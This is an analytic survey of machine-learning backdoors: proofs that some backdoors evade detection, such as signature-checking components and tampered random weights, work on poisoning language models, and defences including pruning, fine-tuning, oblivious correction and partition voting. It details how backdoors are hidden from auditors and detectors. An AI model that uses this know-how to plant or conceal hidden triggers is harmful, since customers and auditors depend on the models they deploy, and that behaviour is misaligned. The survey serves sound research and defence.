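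The signals for scoring candidates are not equally useful for image classifiers. Vision transformers, one type of image classifier, have an attention mechanism, so a defender could check whether they process a trigger patch separately from the rest of the picture. Most of the classifiers described so far are convolutional networks, which generally have no such mechanism. A drop in entropy is easy to measure but not very informative by itself, because a good classifier is already nearly certain about a clear stop sign. STRIP avoids this problem by blending pictures before it measures entropy. The divergence signal adds little, since trigger inversion already looks for patterns that change the label.

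Backdoors in classifiers also respond to approximate triggers, as Qiao and colleagues had already found with patches. Defenders have less need for the memorised text when they are checking a classifier. Bullwinkel and colleagues used it because searching a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and word pieces took too much computation, whereas a defender with a ten-class image model can adjust the pixels directly and search every class.

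## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Every detector described so far catches some backdoors and misses others, but a better detector might catch the ones it misses. Cryptographers have therefore asked whether an attacker could build a backdoor that no existing or future detector could find. They have proved that this is possible for certain kinds of model, but the proofs depend on unproved assumptions and cover fewer models than one might expect.

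### Undetectability as a game

The proofs treat detection as a game. A referee tosses a coin. On heads the referee produces a clean model, and on tails the referee runs the attacker's procedure and gets a backdoored one. A distinguisher, which can be any algorithm, receives the model and guesses which kind it is. Whoever designs the distinguisher may know the attacker's general method, but not the random choices the attacker made. The distinguisher's advantage is

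$$\text{Adv} = \big|2\Pr[\text{correct guess}]-1\big| = \big|\Pr[\text{flag}\mid\text{backdoored}]-\Pr[\text{flag}\mid\text{clean}]\big|.$$

A perfect detector has an advantage of 1 and a coin toss has an advantage of 0. A detector that flags 60% of backdoored models and 48% of clean ones guesses correctly 56% of the time, so its advantage is 0.12.

The guarantee depends on what the distinguisher can access and how much computing power it has. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if nobody can find it by sending queries, and white-box undetectable if nobody can find it even by reading the architecture and all the weights. Computational undetectability covers every algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Statistical undetectability covers every algorithm, however slow, so it requires the clean and backdoored models to have nearly the same probability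 distribution. The usual measure of the difference between the distributions is total variation distance, which equals the highest advantage that any distinguisher could achieve.

Finally, the proofs differ in how small they make the advantage. Cryptographers normally require it to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any power of the problem's size. A weaker requirement, written $o(1)$, is that it shrinks towards zero, however slowly. An advantage of 0.01 is nearly useless for judging a single model, but an auditor with 100,000 models from one supplier could combine the results and be almost certain whether that supplier plants backdoors. A negligible advantage is too small for this to work.

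### A backdoor that checks a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) started this line of research. It describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly sell applicants advice on which digits of the requested amount to change so that the classifier approves the loan.

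In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains the model and produces a backdoor key. The second uses the key to change any input $x$ slightly, giving an input $T(x)$ that a two-class model puts in the opposite class from $x$. The change can be different for every input, so the trigger need not be a fixed pattern like a sticker.

A simple version of such a backdoor divides the values in an input into $n$ groups and checks whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative values. The attacker adds a component to the network that compares these $n$ results with a secret list and overrides the network's answer if they all match. The chance that a given input matches a randomly chosen list is $2^{-n}$, or about one in $10^{30}$ for $n=100$. The attacker can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one value in each group. However, the list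 is stored in the network, so anyone who reads it there can also use the backdoor.

A digital signature removes this weakness. A signature scheme has a signing key, which produces signatures for messages, and a verification key, which checks them. Someone with only the verification key can't feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing signatures for many other messages. The attacker builds the verification key into the network and keeps the signing key. The network treats each input as a message $w$, a bit $y$ for the answer the attacker wants, and a possible signature $\sigma$:

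$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the original classifier and $\tilde h$ is the backdoored one. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the message and writes the signature into the input. This changes at most $n+1$ bits for an $n$-bit signature. For example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A 512-bit signature would fit into the last bits of 512 of them and change each by at most one brightness level out of 256, which nobody would see.

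The proof of undetectability relies on the original and backdoored classifiers giving the same output on every input that doesn't contain a valid signature. Anyone who can only query the classifiers would therefore have to forge a signature to find a difference between them. Secure signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The guarantee is also meaningful at practical sizes, because people already rely on signatures of a few hundred bits.

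This construction works for any classifier, but the proof covers only black-box detection. Someone who inspects the network may notice the component that checks signatures.

Someone who finds the component still can't use the backdoor. Finding a single input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ is infeasible even with full access to the weights, so trigger inversion would not find the trigger. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter's claim that "there is no such thing as a secret backdoor" therefore can't be true of every backdoor. Their substitute patches worked because ordinary networks respond to approximate triggers, but this backdoor responds only to a valid signature, and one wrong bit makes a signature invalid.

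Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor non-replicable because someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one, whereas anyone can copy a trigger like a pair of sunglasses. The strict check also makes the trigger fragile, since compressing the photograph could change some of the 512 bits. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker could use error-correcting codes to tolerate some damage.

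### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues is white-box undetectable, but it applies only to particular kinds of model. The main one is a network with a single hidden layer that uses a method called random Fourier features:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random from a bell curve and never changes them. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$. ($\langle g_i,x\rangle$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.)

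The attacker trains on the customer's data with the correct algorithm but draws the random $g_i$ from a distribution with a secret vector $k$, for which $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts the argument of every cosine by about half a period. Since $\cos(\theta+\pi)=-\cos\theta$, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer. Suppose there are three terms with weights 1, 0.5 and 1, and the cosines are 0.81, −0.59 and 0.31. The sum is about 0.83, so the answer is $+1$. Adding $k$ changes the sum to about −0.83 and the answer to $-1$.

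The attacker's vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of $k$, while honest ones are spread smoothly. In every other direction the two sets look alike. Methods such as spectral signatures, which look for the direction with the most spread, find nothing because the layers are spread about as widely as honest vectors. Any efficient method for telling the two sets apart without knowing $k$ would also solve some well-studied problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and if they are, no efficient method can detect the backdoor without $k$.

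A model could therefore contain the backdoor even if its supplier proved cryptographically that they had run the right algorithm on the right data. To rule this out, the customer would also have to check where the random numbers used in training came from.

The construction has two limits. Anyone who obtains one input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get $k$, and then use the backdoor on any input. The construction also assumes that training changes only the last layer, whereas in most neural networks it changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive training of all the layers. Their similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs has the same limit.

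Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, raise a different objection, which is that the key to even an undetectable backdoor is of little use if outsiders can fool the model just as well with ordinary adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that natural adversarial examples need much larger changes to the input than the backdoor does, growing like $\sqrt d$ for an input with $d$ values, compared with $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon$. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, for the cosine network, an efficient attacker without the key can do better than one who has it, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. If this is right, the proof of undetectability still holds, but the backdoor gives its owner no advantage over other attackers.

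The objection matters less for a model that is otherwise robust. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. An attacker could use the signature construction to produce a classifier that answers every feasible query the same way as one of these, yet has an adversarial example next to every input. No test that relies on queries could then certify that a classifier is robust.

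### Hiding the backdoor in scrambled code

Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) went beyond networks with one hidden layer by using program obfuscation. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this turns black-box guarantees into white-box ones for a class of neural networks and for language models.

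A scrambled program doesn't look like an ordinary trained network, so if only backdoored models contained one, a distinguisher could look for it. These results therefore require honest models to contain scrambled programs too. A customer who expects an ordinary network could refuse any model that contains one, and the theorem would not protect the attacker. This kind of obfuscation is also far too inefficient for practical use today.

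### Pretrained image classifiers

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) tried to prove white-box undetectability for the image classifiers that people download. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, changes the last layers of a trained network.

The proof relies on the assumed difficulty of a problem called sparse PCA detection. A distinguisher receives random vectors with $d$ entries and has to decide between two possible sources:

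$$\mathcal N(0,I_d)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal N(0,I_d+\theta vv^{\top}).$$

No known efficient method can distinguish pure noise from noise that is slightly more spread out along one secret direction $v$, provided the extra spread $\theta$ is small enough. The direction $v$ has only a few nonzero entries out of $d$. The evidence that no such method exists comes from the planted clique conjecture, an older conjecture about finding hidden groups in random networks of points.

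Let $f$ be a benign pretrained classifier, $f'$ the same classifier with random noise added to some of its weights, and $\tilde f$ the backdoored classifier, which has the same kind of noise plus a faint signal. If sparse PCA detection is hard and the signal is weak enough relative to the noise, then for every efficient distinguisher $G$,

$$\big|\Pr[G(\tilde f)=1]-\Pr[G(f')=1]\big| = o(1)$$

as the layers get wider. Choudhary and colleagues point out that this bound is weaker than the negligible one for signatures.

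They tested the attack on three architectures and three datasets, with ten random seeds for each combination.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
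| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| House numbers | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| German road signs | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| German road signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| German road signs | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, but the other networks lost between 5.9 and 9.1. On road signs, the success rate also varied a lot from seed to seed, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points.

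Three trigger-inversion methods, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, had a mean advantage of 0.12 at telling $\tilde f$ from $f'$. That may be no better than chance. If each combination had ten backdoored and ten reference models, flagging models by coin toss would give an average advantage of about 0.18, because the advantage is an absolute value, so random differences don't cancel out. However, the failure of three existing detectors adds little support to a theorem about all possible detectors.

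### Does the noisy model count as clean?

The clean model in this theorem is a constructed model, $f'$, rather than a classifier straight from training, because nobody knows the probability distribution of ordinary trained weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that $f'$ must count as clean because the noise is too weak to change what the classifier does, so any detector that flags $\tilde f$ would flag a harmless model about as often. In their tests, $f$ and $f'$ gave the same answer on 97.17 to 99.97% of inputs.

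This is a good argument against detectors that must be right about every harmless model. But a customer only needs a detector that is right about the models honest suppliers deliver, and those suppliers have little reason to add random noise to finished weights. The theorem does not rule out a test that accepts ordinary trained models and rejects both $f'$ and $\tilde f$. Such a test would raise false alarms only about models that hardly anyone ships.

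Suppose the customer can get the original weights of $f$, perhaps because the attacker altered a well-known public model. She can compare the two files and see that somebody changed the weights. The theorem still applies, because $f'$ also differs from $f$, so she can't efficiently tell whether the change is harmless noise or a backdoor, but she can use the original instead.

The difference in accuracy is a further problem. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reference models had a mean accuracy of 86.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the backdoored models had a mean of 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The distinguisher can use test data in the game, so it can measure accuracy. If both sets of accuracies follow bell curves, flagging every model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and almost none of the reference models. This rule would have an advantage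 of about 0.94, far higher than that of the three detectors.

The theorem is about what happens as layers become ever wider, so this result doesn't contradict it. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable in this network at its actual size. The same test would be much less useful for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where the accuracy loss was 0.2 points. A real customer would also need to know what accuracy to expect, which she could look up for a popular architecture.

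A second paper from 2026, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* by Eggen and colleagues, also concerns modern classifiers but does not fully prove white-box undetectability. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the evidence that its backdoors resist several defences as empirical, so a new detector could still defeat them.

### Distant inputs with nearly equal outputs

Bogdanov and colleagues prove statistical undetectability for deep networks, so their result covers even distinguishers with unlimited computing power. The network has to satisfy three constraints:

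1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers from a bell curve, which training never changes. It turns $n$ input values into a smaller number $m$.
2. The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. They can't move two close points very far apart or two distant points very close together.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

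For any efficient training method that produces such networks, there is a backdoored version with two properties. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, including all their weights, is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$. And the strength of the backdoor is at least about

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. (Both expressions leave out constants and slowly growing factors.) Strength compares the owner of the backdoor with everyone else. If the owner can find two inputs whose outputs are 0.001 apart, and the best that an efficient outsider can do is 0.1, the strength is 100.

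The key is a list $z$ of $n$ plus and minus ones that the first layer turns into almost zero. Adding $z$ to an input therefore barely changes the output:

$$M(x+z)\approx M(x).$$

This backdoor lets the attacker change every pixel of a picture and have the model treat it as almost the same picture. The theorem doesn't give the attacker a way to make the model misclassify a stop sign, let alone assign it to a class of their choice. By the two conditions at the start of this report, it isn't a trigger backdoor. It could still cause harm in a system that is supposed to detect changes. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a model's creator reveals $z$ to prove that they trained it.

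When the first layer has only one output, the matrix is a list of $n$ random numbers, and $z$ divides them into two piles with nearly equal totals. Finding a very even split is hard, but an attacker can easily plant one by choosing the piles first and then drawing numbers that balance. The planted split is hard to detect because a long random list already has a huge number of nearly even splits among its $2^n$ possible splits. With $m$ outputs, one split must balance $m$ lists at once, and the chance that a random split balances them all to within a small tolerance $\kappa$ is roughly $\kappa^m$. Good splits therefore exist without planting as long as $2^n\kappa^m$ is at least about 1, or $\kappa\ge 2^{-n/m}$, which is the source of the exponential in the theorem.

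### How large the network has to be

To test their construction, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of clothing, with $n=784$ pixels and $m=256$ outputs from the first layer. It produced a representation of each picture rather than a label. A final layer with ten class scores would have squeezed many dimensions into a few and broken the second constraint, so the theorem doesn't directly cover an ordinary ten-class classifier. (A separate linear classifier trained on the representations was about 89% accurate.)

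At this size, the theorem guarantees very little. A backdoor is meaningful only if its strength is above 1. Since $2^{784/256}$ is about 8 and $\sqrt{784\times256}$ is 448, the formula gives a strength of about 0.02, ignoring the missing constants, even before dividing by $\beta$.

Undetectability is also weak at this size. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a simple test that sums the squares of all the numbers in the first layer. Planting the key lowers the expected total by almost $m$, while the total's standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2mn}$. For the clothing network, the shift is about 0.4 standard deviations, giving the test an advantage of about 0.16. To lower that to 0.01, the first layer would have to compress its input by a factor of about 800, leaving roughly one number to represent a 784-pixel picture. A better test could only make this requirement stricter.

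Other experiments suggest that much stronger backdoors are possible. With random matrices that had 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, the planted key gave results 200 to 400 million times closer to zero than the best result from three search algorithms. But Bogdanov and colleagues' statistical guarantee does not cover a key this strong, because such an even split would almost never occur by chance. They think efficient algorithms might still be unable to detect it, but have not proved this. They also leave the exact total variation distance for networks of practical size to future work.

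### Detecting the triggered input instead

Even if nobody can tell that a model has a backdoor, a filter might detect the trigger in an input. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) studies this problem as a game, which *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) summarises. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from some class, and the defender has to flag the trigger when the function receives it.

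They also show that if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, an efficient defence exists. A defender can use the suspect model to label many ordinary inputs, then train a new model on those labels. The trigger is so rare that these inputs almost certainly don't include it, so the new model learns the ordinary behaviour without the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on each incoming input and flags it if they disagree. This works only if the attacker can't pick a trigger that the new model also gets wrong. It also produces false alarms, since if the models disagree on 1% of ordinary inputs, the defender will flag that 1%.

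If indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. A circuit is a program built from simple logical operations. Such obfuscation would let an attacker scramble the program so that even a defender who has all of it can't recognise the trigger. Neural networks can represent any such circuit, as Goldwasser and colleagues note, so no efficient defence can work for every network. But an attacker who writes a scrambled circuit into a network has much more control than one who has to obtain the network by training. The networks that training produces may be easier to defend.

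### Attackers who control only data

The attackers in these proofs are trainers, publishers or others who can shape the model directly.

| Result | What the attacker controls | Can the distinguisher read the weights? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | the finished network | no | computational, negligible advantage |
| Random Fourier features | the random numbers used in training | yes | computational, negligible advantage |
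| Kalavasis and colleagues | the network, including scrambled circuits | yes | computational |
| Choudhary and colleagues | the weights of a pretrained network | yes | computational, $o(1)$ advantage |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | the random numbers in the first layer | yes | statistical, advantage of about $\sqrt{m/n}$ |

None of the attackers in these proofs merely contributes training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that data poisoning would usually fail to meet their white-box standard for undetectability, because methods such as spectral signatures can find its traces. This is weak evidence for their suspicion, since some poisoning attacks already evade those methods.

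Kaneko examines whether poisoning could give an attacker another kind of cryptographic protection. The attacker has a secret rule $V$, where $V(x)=1$ if $x$ contains a trigger, and uses poisoned data to teach a network this rule. With this protection, the attacker could keep making new triggers, but a defender who had seen many examples still couldn't work out the rule.

Kaneko proves that this is impossible if information about $V$ enters training only through the labels of the examples. Training takes examples labelled by $V$ and returns a model that follows $V$ on new inputs, so training is itself an algorithm for learning $V$. It therefore can't install a $V$ that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training to recover any $V$ it can install.

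The experiments used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they are only indirect evidence about image classifiers. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, it was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained one copy of each model to respond to triggers, and the defender trained another to recognise them.

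With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed the easy rule on 86 to 94% of new inputs, and the defender's models recognised it on 85 to 93%. With the hard rule, both stayed at chance, about 50%. The attacker's models still fit 82 to 87% of their training examples, so they had memorised many answers without learning the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, so this experiment shows a limit of ordinary training rather than of all efficient algorithms.

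A second experiment used triggers made up of one to ten specific strings that had to appear together. The attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples. When the defender had to find likely triggers by trigger inversion and label them by the model's response, rules with one or two strings took no more examples than before. Rules with three to eight strings took somewhat more, and with ten strings most attempts did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. Finding triggered inputs was therefore harder than learning the rule from them.

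The theorem assumes that the defender has those inputs with correct labels, and such a defender already knows that the model has a backdoor. Kaneko states that recovering the rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists, so the theorem does not help a customer who has a finished model and only clean pictures. The theorem also does not cover attacks in which the poisoned examples differ from the inputs the attacker will use later. The hidden-trigger attack on images is probably one of these, because its poisoned pictures never contain the trigger.

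Kaneko's result therefore means that attackers who control only labelled examples cannot plant a secret rule that training can learn but a defender with the same examples cannot. It doesn't show that a detector can find every backdoor these attackers plant. A yellow square is easy to learn from examples, but none of these proofs settles whether an efficient algorithm could always find such a trigger without examples. Kaneko's result doesn't affect the proofs about trainers and publishers, because those attackers don't have to rely on labels.

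## Defences that do not need to find the backdoor

A customer mainly wants correct answers, and she might get them from a suspect model without learning whether it has a backdoor, even if the backdoor would be provably undetectable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this approach to washing your hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

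### Asking the model other questions

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers from 0 to 99 and drops the hundreds, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add 37 and 45, a user can pick a random number such as 20 and have the program compute 37 + 20 and 45 − 20. The program then adds the two answers, 57 and 25, to get 82. Each of the three answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. After many repetitions with other random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct, and the user doesn't need to find out which questions the program gets wrong.

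Something similar works for a model if the right answer is a linear function of the input, as it might be for a simple credit score. Suppose an attacker submits an input $x^*$ with a trigger, for which the model would return 500 when the right score is 10. The defender queries the model only on two other inputs, 8 and 10 units from $x^*$ in the same direction along a straight line. Each of them, taken by itself, is a random input, so it is unlikely to contain a trigger. The model returns 26 and 30. The score rises by 2 per unit, so she follows the line back to $x^*$ and gets $26 - 8\times2 = 10$. In case one of the outputs was wrong, she repeats this with other lines and takes the median.

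The method magnifies small errors. If the model had answered 26.1 and 29.9, the result would have been 10.9, so errors of 0.1 would have grown to 0.9. This gets worse as the number $n$ of input values grows, because random points in many dimensions are nearly all far from $x^*$, and at nearly the same distance. (In a ball centred on $x^*$, only a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the volume lies within half the radius.)

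Randomised smoothing also runs the model on other inputs, but these are close to $x^*$. An attacker who controls the model can corrupt its output on every input in that neighbourhood without noticeably lowering its accuracy.

Removing a backdoor this way doesn't reveal that it was there. To expose it, the defender would need an input for which the corrected answer differs from the model's. Apart from inputs the model gets wrong through ordinary error, she couldn't find one without the trigger.

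### What the theorems assume

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a defence secure if its output is essentially the same as that of a model the customer would trust, no matter which suspect model she started with. The attacker's choices then barely affect the result.

For linear functions, if the suspect model is within $\delta/(20n)$ of the right answer on all but a small share of inputs, the corrected answer is within $\delta$ of the trusted one on every input, including any the attacker picks, except with negligible probability. The correction needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, whereas learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples proportional to $n$. A similar theorem covers polynomials of degree $d$, but the error can grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$.

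If the defender has honestly labelled examples with only random noise in the labels, she can also estimate and subtract any constant bias the attacker introduced. The corrected answers are then right on average, and errors grow more slowly with $n$.

The theorem for yes-or-no classifiers produces a whole clean model. Write each of the $n$ inputs as $+1$ or $-1$. Any function of them is a weighted sum of products of inputs:

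$$h(x)=\sum_{S}\hat h(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i.$$

Suppose every nonzero weight in the true function $h$ has absolute value at least $\tau$. If the average squared distance between the suspect model $\tilde f$ and $h$ is below $\tau^2/4$, each weight in $\tilde f$ differs from the corresponding weight in $h$ by less than $\tau/2$. Every product with a nonzero weight in $h$ therefore has a weight larger than $\tau/2$ in absolute value in $\tilde f$, and a known algorithm can find these products by querying $\tilde f$. The defender takes only the list of products from the suspect model. She estimates their weights from her own labelled examples, so the attacker cannot influence those estimates.

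Cleaning a model can take much less computation than learning one from scratch. For example, no known algorithm can learn the functions computed by decision trees of depth $\log_2 n$ from random examples in polynomial time, but the defender can clean a model of such a function in polynomial time.

The defender can test the suspect model's accuracy on a sample, but she generally has to assume that the true function belongs to one of the families of functions that the theorems cover. The theorems also assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a known set and that any labelled examples she needs have not been tampered with. Photographs are not spread uniformly over such a set, and nobody has shown that a low-degree function of the pixels can determine whether a photograph shows a stop sign. The suspect model must also be very accurate. For decision trees, its error rate must be on the order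 of $1/n^2$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, or about one in 10,000 with 100 inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

People have more often tried to remove backdoors from image classifiers by fine-tuning the classifiers on clean pictures. The toy derivative from the section on poisoned data suggests why this can work poorly, since clean pictures don't directly change $b$, the weight on the trigger.

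Fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor indirectly, because the neurons that detect the trigger may also respond to ordinary features, and adjusting them for those features can disturb how they detect the trigger. Many trainers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies $b$ by $1-0.0000005$, so 10,000 steps lower it by only about 0.5%. Larger steps would disturb the backdoor more, but they would also disturb everything else the network has learned.

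*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested clean fine-tuning on a retriever, the part of a search system that picks documents for a language model to read. Before fine-tuning, the system's answers scored 53.99 on ordinary questions and 25.62 on triggered ones, a gap of 28.4 points. After 5 to 30 passes over 27,500 clean examples, with or without first removing 30% of the weights, the gap was between 28.6 and 30.1 points. This result is for a retriever rather than a classifier, but it is consistent with the derivative.

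### Pruning

To prune a network, the defender runs clean pictures through it, ranks the neurons by average activation, and deletes the least active. This is meant to disable a backdoor whose trigger uses neurons that are inactive on ordinary pictures, like the ones Gu and colleagues found in their sign classifier. Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, adds a round of fine-tuning to recover the accuracy lost in pruning.

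Defenders often have to give up a lot of model quality to weaken the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) applied fine-pruning to a model that generates molecules. Pruning 10% left the attack success rate at 95%, and pruning 20% lowered it to 67%. Pruning 30% lowered it to 54%, but the share of valid molecules among the model's ordinary outputs also dropped from 97% to 86%.

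*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) found the same trade-off in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. Its backdoor stays dormant until the model's owner makes the model "unlearn" certain training examples. Once active, the backdoor kept a high success rate across a wide range of pruning levels, and by the time that rate clearly fell, accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen substantially too. Testing pruning before the unlearning would be misleading, because the backdoor's success rate is low at that stage whether or not the model has been pruned.

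*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) pruned spiking networks, which process brief pulses instead of still pictures, until they had lost four percentage points of accuracy. The attack success rate didn't change in three of the tests. The largest drop was 28 points, with a standard error of 27, so it could easily be chance. The paper's explanation is that when the poison is correctly labelled, the network detects the trigger with neurons it also uses to classify ordinary inputs. If so, pruning can't remove the backdoor without also harming ordinary classification.

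### Backdoors that return

A low attack success rate right after treatment doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Customers often train a model further on new data, and an attacker may get a few poisoned examples into that data. Several papers from 2026 simulate this.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested language-model adapters (small sets of extra weights) after a defence had cut the backdoor's success rate to 0%. One training pass over five poisoned examples raised it to 100%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that in pruned models that answer questions about images, the backdoor regained a high success rate after training on as few as 50 poisoned examples. The paper's own method slowed this return.

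These figures are hard to interpret without a control, because a model that never had a backdoor might also learn one quickly from the same examples. In that case, the backdoor's quick return would not show that the defence had left part of it behind. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) offers a fairer test by comparing its vision transformers with an idealised removal. Its own method came close to that standard, with an average attack success rate of 12.48% after reactivation, but four well-known defences did not. A fifth, PAM, held up against BadNets and warping but not against Narcissus, the attack that needs only a few correctly labelled pictures.

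### Deep Partition Aggregation

None of these repairs comes with a guarantee. A certified defence offers one, by limiting in advance how much any poisoned example can influence the answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by splitting up the training data:

1. Assign every training example to one of $k$ parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself.
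2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let the $k$ models vote on each new input, with ties going to the class that has the lower number.

Adding or deleting a training example changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, and "stop" gets 150 votes, "speed limit" 60 and other classes 40. Each part that the attacker changes can at most move one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead of 90 by 2. After 44 changes the vote is at worst 106 to 104, and after 45 it could be 105 to 105. Changing fewer than 45 parts therefore can't alter the result, whatever the attacker puts in them. In general, if class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the answer is safe against

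$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

additions or deletions. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie, so in the example $r$ is 45 or 44, depending on the class numbers. Altering an existing example counts twice, as a deletion and an addition, because the altered example may land in a different part. The guarantee then covers 22 altered pictures.

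The proof holds only if training is exactly repeatable. Otherwise, a change in one part of the training data could by chance affect a model trained on another part. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples before training and fix the random seed for each part.

The drawback is that each model is trained on very little data. The table shows the vote's accuracy without an attack and the number of additions or deletions for which at least half of the test pictures are both correctly classified and certified.

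| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes for half the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German road signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German road signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

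This guarantee is useful on digits. On CIFAR-10, the customer loses a lot of accuracy for protection against nine added pictures out of 50,000, while the Narcissus attack needs about 25. The vote may well withstand more poisoned pictures than that, but this isn't guaranteed. The 250 small CIFAR-10 models take only about two and a half hours to train on one graphics processor, but the customer has to run all of them on every input.

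Researchers have tried to improve defences based on voting. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) trains models on random samples of the data instead of fixed parts, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses every example to train several models. Voting may not have much room for improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from as little data as possible.

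### When the input carries a trigger

The theorem applies to any fixed input, including a stop sign with a sticker on it. If "stop" wins the vote on that picture by 150 to 60, and the attacker has tampered with fewer than 45 parts of the training data, the certificate guarantees that models trained on the untampered data would also have called it a stop sign.

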